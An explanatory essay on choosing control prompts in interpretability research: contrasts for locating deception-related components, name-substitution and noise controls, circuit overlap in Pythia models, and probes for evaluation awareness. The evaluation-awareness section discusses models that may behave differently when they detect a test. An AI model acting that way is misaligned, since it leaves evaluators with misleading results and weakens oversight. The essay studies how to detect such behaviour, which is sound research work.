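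### An honest instruction and a deceptive one

Suppose a researcher wants to find the components involved in deception. The obvious contrast is between an instruction to answer honestly and one to deceive the reader. The second instruction contains the word "deceive", asks for a false answer, and asks the model to mislead someone. The first two rows below can't separate these three features, but the other four can.

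| Instruction | Contains "deceive" | Asks for a false answer | Asks the model to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | No | No | No |
| Deceive the reader with a false answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer honestly and do not deceive the reader | Yes | No | No |
| State a false answer as if it were true | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give a false answer and say that it is false | No | Yes | No |
| Leave a wrong impression, using only true statements | No | No | Yes |

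A component that responds to the word should stand out in rows two and three, one that responds to false answers in rows two, four and five, and one that responds to misleading people in rows two, four and six. Real components may well respond to a mixture of these.

Even six instructions don't rule out every alternative explanation. If the true answer to every question is "yes", every false answer is "no", so the researcher needs an equal number of questions whose true answer is "no". Each instruction also needs several wordings, because words like "false" and "wrong" could have effects of their own. An unusual but harmless instruction, such as answering in rhyme, would help show whether a component merely responds to odd requests. The researcher also has to read the answers, because if the model refuses to deceive anyone, the contrast may pick out components involved in refusing.

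Some accompanying differences are part of what the researcher means to vary. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the tone of a negative advertisement, because the tone is part of what makes it negative. Likewise, a researcher who defines deception as stating falsehoods to mislead people should let falsehood vary with the instruction, but one whose definition also includes misleading truths should hold falsehood fixed.

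### Three controls for one sentence

A control prompt provides a baseline and also determines which fact about the behavior the experiment can explain. For the John and Mary sentence, one control replaces the second "John" with "Alex", and another replaces it with "Mary". A third leaves the text alone and adds strong random noise to the embedding of the second "John", much as Meng and colleagues did with the names of landmarks.

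| Feature of the original sentence | "Alex" control | "Mary" control | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other words | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A recognizable name in the second clause | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Only two people | Kept only in the first clause | Kept | Unclear |
| Some name occurs twice | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| "Mary" is the right answer | Lost, with no right answer | Reversed, to "John" | Lost |
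| The input is one that some text could produce | Kept | Kept | Usually lost |

The "Alex" control helps explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" rather than having no preference. The "Mary" control helps explain why it prefers "Mary" rather than preferring "John". Noise helps explain why it prefers "Mary" rather than being unable to read the second name.

These are different things to explain, and they can involve different components. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a head that detects that a name is repeated, but not which one, can show up with the "Alex" control but not with the "Mary" control, where a name still occurs twice. A head that only marks words as names would show up only with noise.

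Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with substituting words on several tasks and found that the two methods could lead researchers to different parts of a model. They recommend substituting words, because noise can put the network into states it doesn't normally enter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also warns that replacing a model's activity with zeros, averages or activity from another prompt can lead researchers to recover different circuits for the same model and task.

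The "Mary" control also changes whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Swapping the two names in that clause as well separates the effect of the name from the effect of its position.

| Opening clause | Name in the second clause | Repeated name | Its position in the opening clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | John | First |
| John and Mary | Mary | Mary | Second |
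| Mary and John | John | John | Second |
| Mary and John | Mary | Mary | First |

A head that passes on the repeated name should group the first row with the third, while one that passes on that name's position should group the first with the fourth. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover head did the same job in different sentence templates even though it carried entirely different internal signals in each.

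### Circuits that looked specialized

Different prompts can also yield different components when the mechanism is the same. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by varying how common the prompt's words were while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. In the control prompts, random words of similar frequency replaced the second copy of the five words.

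The researchers drew prompts from four frequency ranges and from a mix of them. They took three samples of prompts for each of these five conditions. For each sample, they searched for a circuit, meaning a set of connections between components, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized. In every model, circuits from the same frequency range overlapped more than circuits from different ranges, though only by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the largest model, on average, only 27 percent of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions.

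The researchers then tested the circuits on one another's prompts. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions' prompts by 81 to 97 percent as much as on prompts from their own condition, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly on their own. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the accuracy that the connections common to all five lacked.

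The search seems to have produced much of the apparent specialization. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range, yet those circuits worked about equally well on each other's test prompts. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between samples can determine which ones the search keeps.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on the prompts a circuit came from. It appeared when activity from the control prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, but largely disappeared when zeros were used instead. The replacement activity may therefore have created the advantage, but zeros also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to near chance, which would make a real difference hard to see.

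To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a pairing it had memorized. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Comparing prompts that differ by one token can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when the model uses a different one for each prompt.

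*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found that circuits often failed on other variants of a task, but its variants changed more than how common the words were, such as the number of people in a sentence. Together, the two results suggest that differences in components are poor evidence of different mechanisms until someone has tested each circuit on the other prompts.

### Detecting tests or detecting their format

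Researchers who study evaluation awareness want to know whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, since test results would be misleading if the model behaved differently during tests. They commonly train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activity, on prompts of both kinds. But test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests, so the probe might learn only what tests look like.

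*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked some of these simpler explanations. Its probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one 81.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a classifier that used only prompt length and 59.8% for one that counted special characters. Guessing would give 50%. Neither feature alone probably explains the result, but these comparisons do not rule out the prompt's overall layout as an explanation.

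In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format separately from purpose, using four sets of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first and third sets below, and a second probe on all four.

| Prompts | Standard probe: classified as tests | Probe trained on all four sets: classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
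| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe seems to respond to features like multiple-choice options and not to formality.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. An opening line from a dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test, so the probe may have learned to recognize the source. One language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote all the user requests, so the probe could also have learned DeepSeek-V3's style. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the sets are stand-ins and the results come from one model and one kind of probe.

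It is also unclear whether the standard probe was wrong about the rewritten requests. A model has only the text to go on, and a multiple-choice question is good evidence of a test. Fong and Grimmer point out more generally that an author's intentions can affect readers only through the content of the text. If a model represents that it is being tested, a rewritten request could reasonably trigger that representation. To distinguish a response to the format itself from an inference that the prompt is a test, a researcher could keep the multiple-choice format and add a believable explanation that the question comes from someone who needs the answer.

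*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same underlying task and were matched in style, length and topic, but one presented the task as a request for help and the other as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark. The researchers think this matching makes it unlikely that the probe captured unrelated features. They evaluated the probe on four separate datasets.

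The matching removes many of the differences that affected earlier probes, but the pairs still differ in words about testing. Adjusting for those words would remove the contrast, as it would with "loved" and "hated" in the reviews. Ordinary requests with similar vocabulary, such as a student asking for help with a practice exam, would make a useful check. Even a probe that passed this check would show only that the information is present, since a component can respond to a test without contributing to how the model behaves during it.

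### Minimal pairs, more pairs and a stated population

The simplest remedy is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ as little as possible. This rules out many alternative explanations, but the smallest change to the text can still alter several properties, as "Alex" does. Fong and Grimmer point out that even a perfectly clean contrast measures the effect only in that text, and the effect may be larger or smaller when the surrounding words are different.

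It also helps to include pairs of prompts whose differences should not matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, distinguish changes that preserve the concept a task depends on from changes that alter it. They propose this distinction for testing how models reason, but it applies equally well to components. A head that detects repeated names should behave differently when the repetition is removed, but much the same when "store" is replaced with "park". Kim and Kim concede that it can be hard to know whether a change has altered only the intended structure.

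Using many pairs helps only if the unwanted differences vary from pair to pair. Suppose that the property changes a component's activity by 3 units and that the other differences in pair *i* change it by *n*ᵢ. The average change over all the pairs is then

3 + (the average of the *n*ᵢ).

If the *n*ᵢ are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, the average over 16 pairs estimates the 3-unit effect with a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5. But if every pair also contains a word that adds 1 unit, the average settles at 4 however many pairs the researcher adds. New pairs should therefore vary in vocabulary, format and author, so that they don't all share the same error.

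The researcher should also test any explanation on prompts other than the ones that suggested it. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) warn that discovering a property and estimating its effect from the same data risks overfitting, and they propose splitting the sample. Someone who notices that a head responds to repeated names in one half of the prompts can check this in the other half.

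Finally, researchers can state which prompts a claim covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each result as an average over a declared population of inputs and a declared population of interventions. For activation patching, the score for one pair of prompts is

(patched − control) / (original − control),

limited to values between 0 and 1, where each term is a logit difference. This is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. The control appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a score from "Alex" controls is not an estimate of the score from "Mary" controls.

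A stated population also makes it possible to calculate how many tests a claim needs. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee uses a standard bound on the number of independent tests:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of missing it. A margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. The bound applies only if the researcher fixes the number in advance, so Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid when someone checks the results along the way and stops early.

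These guarantees cover sampling error but not a badly chosen population. If every control sentence in the population introduces a third person, 18,445 tests will give a precise estimate of the combined effect of removing the repetition and adding a person.
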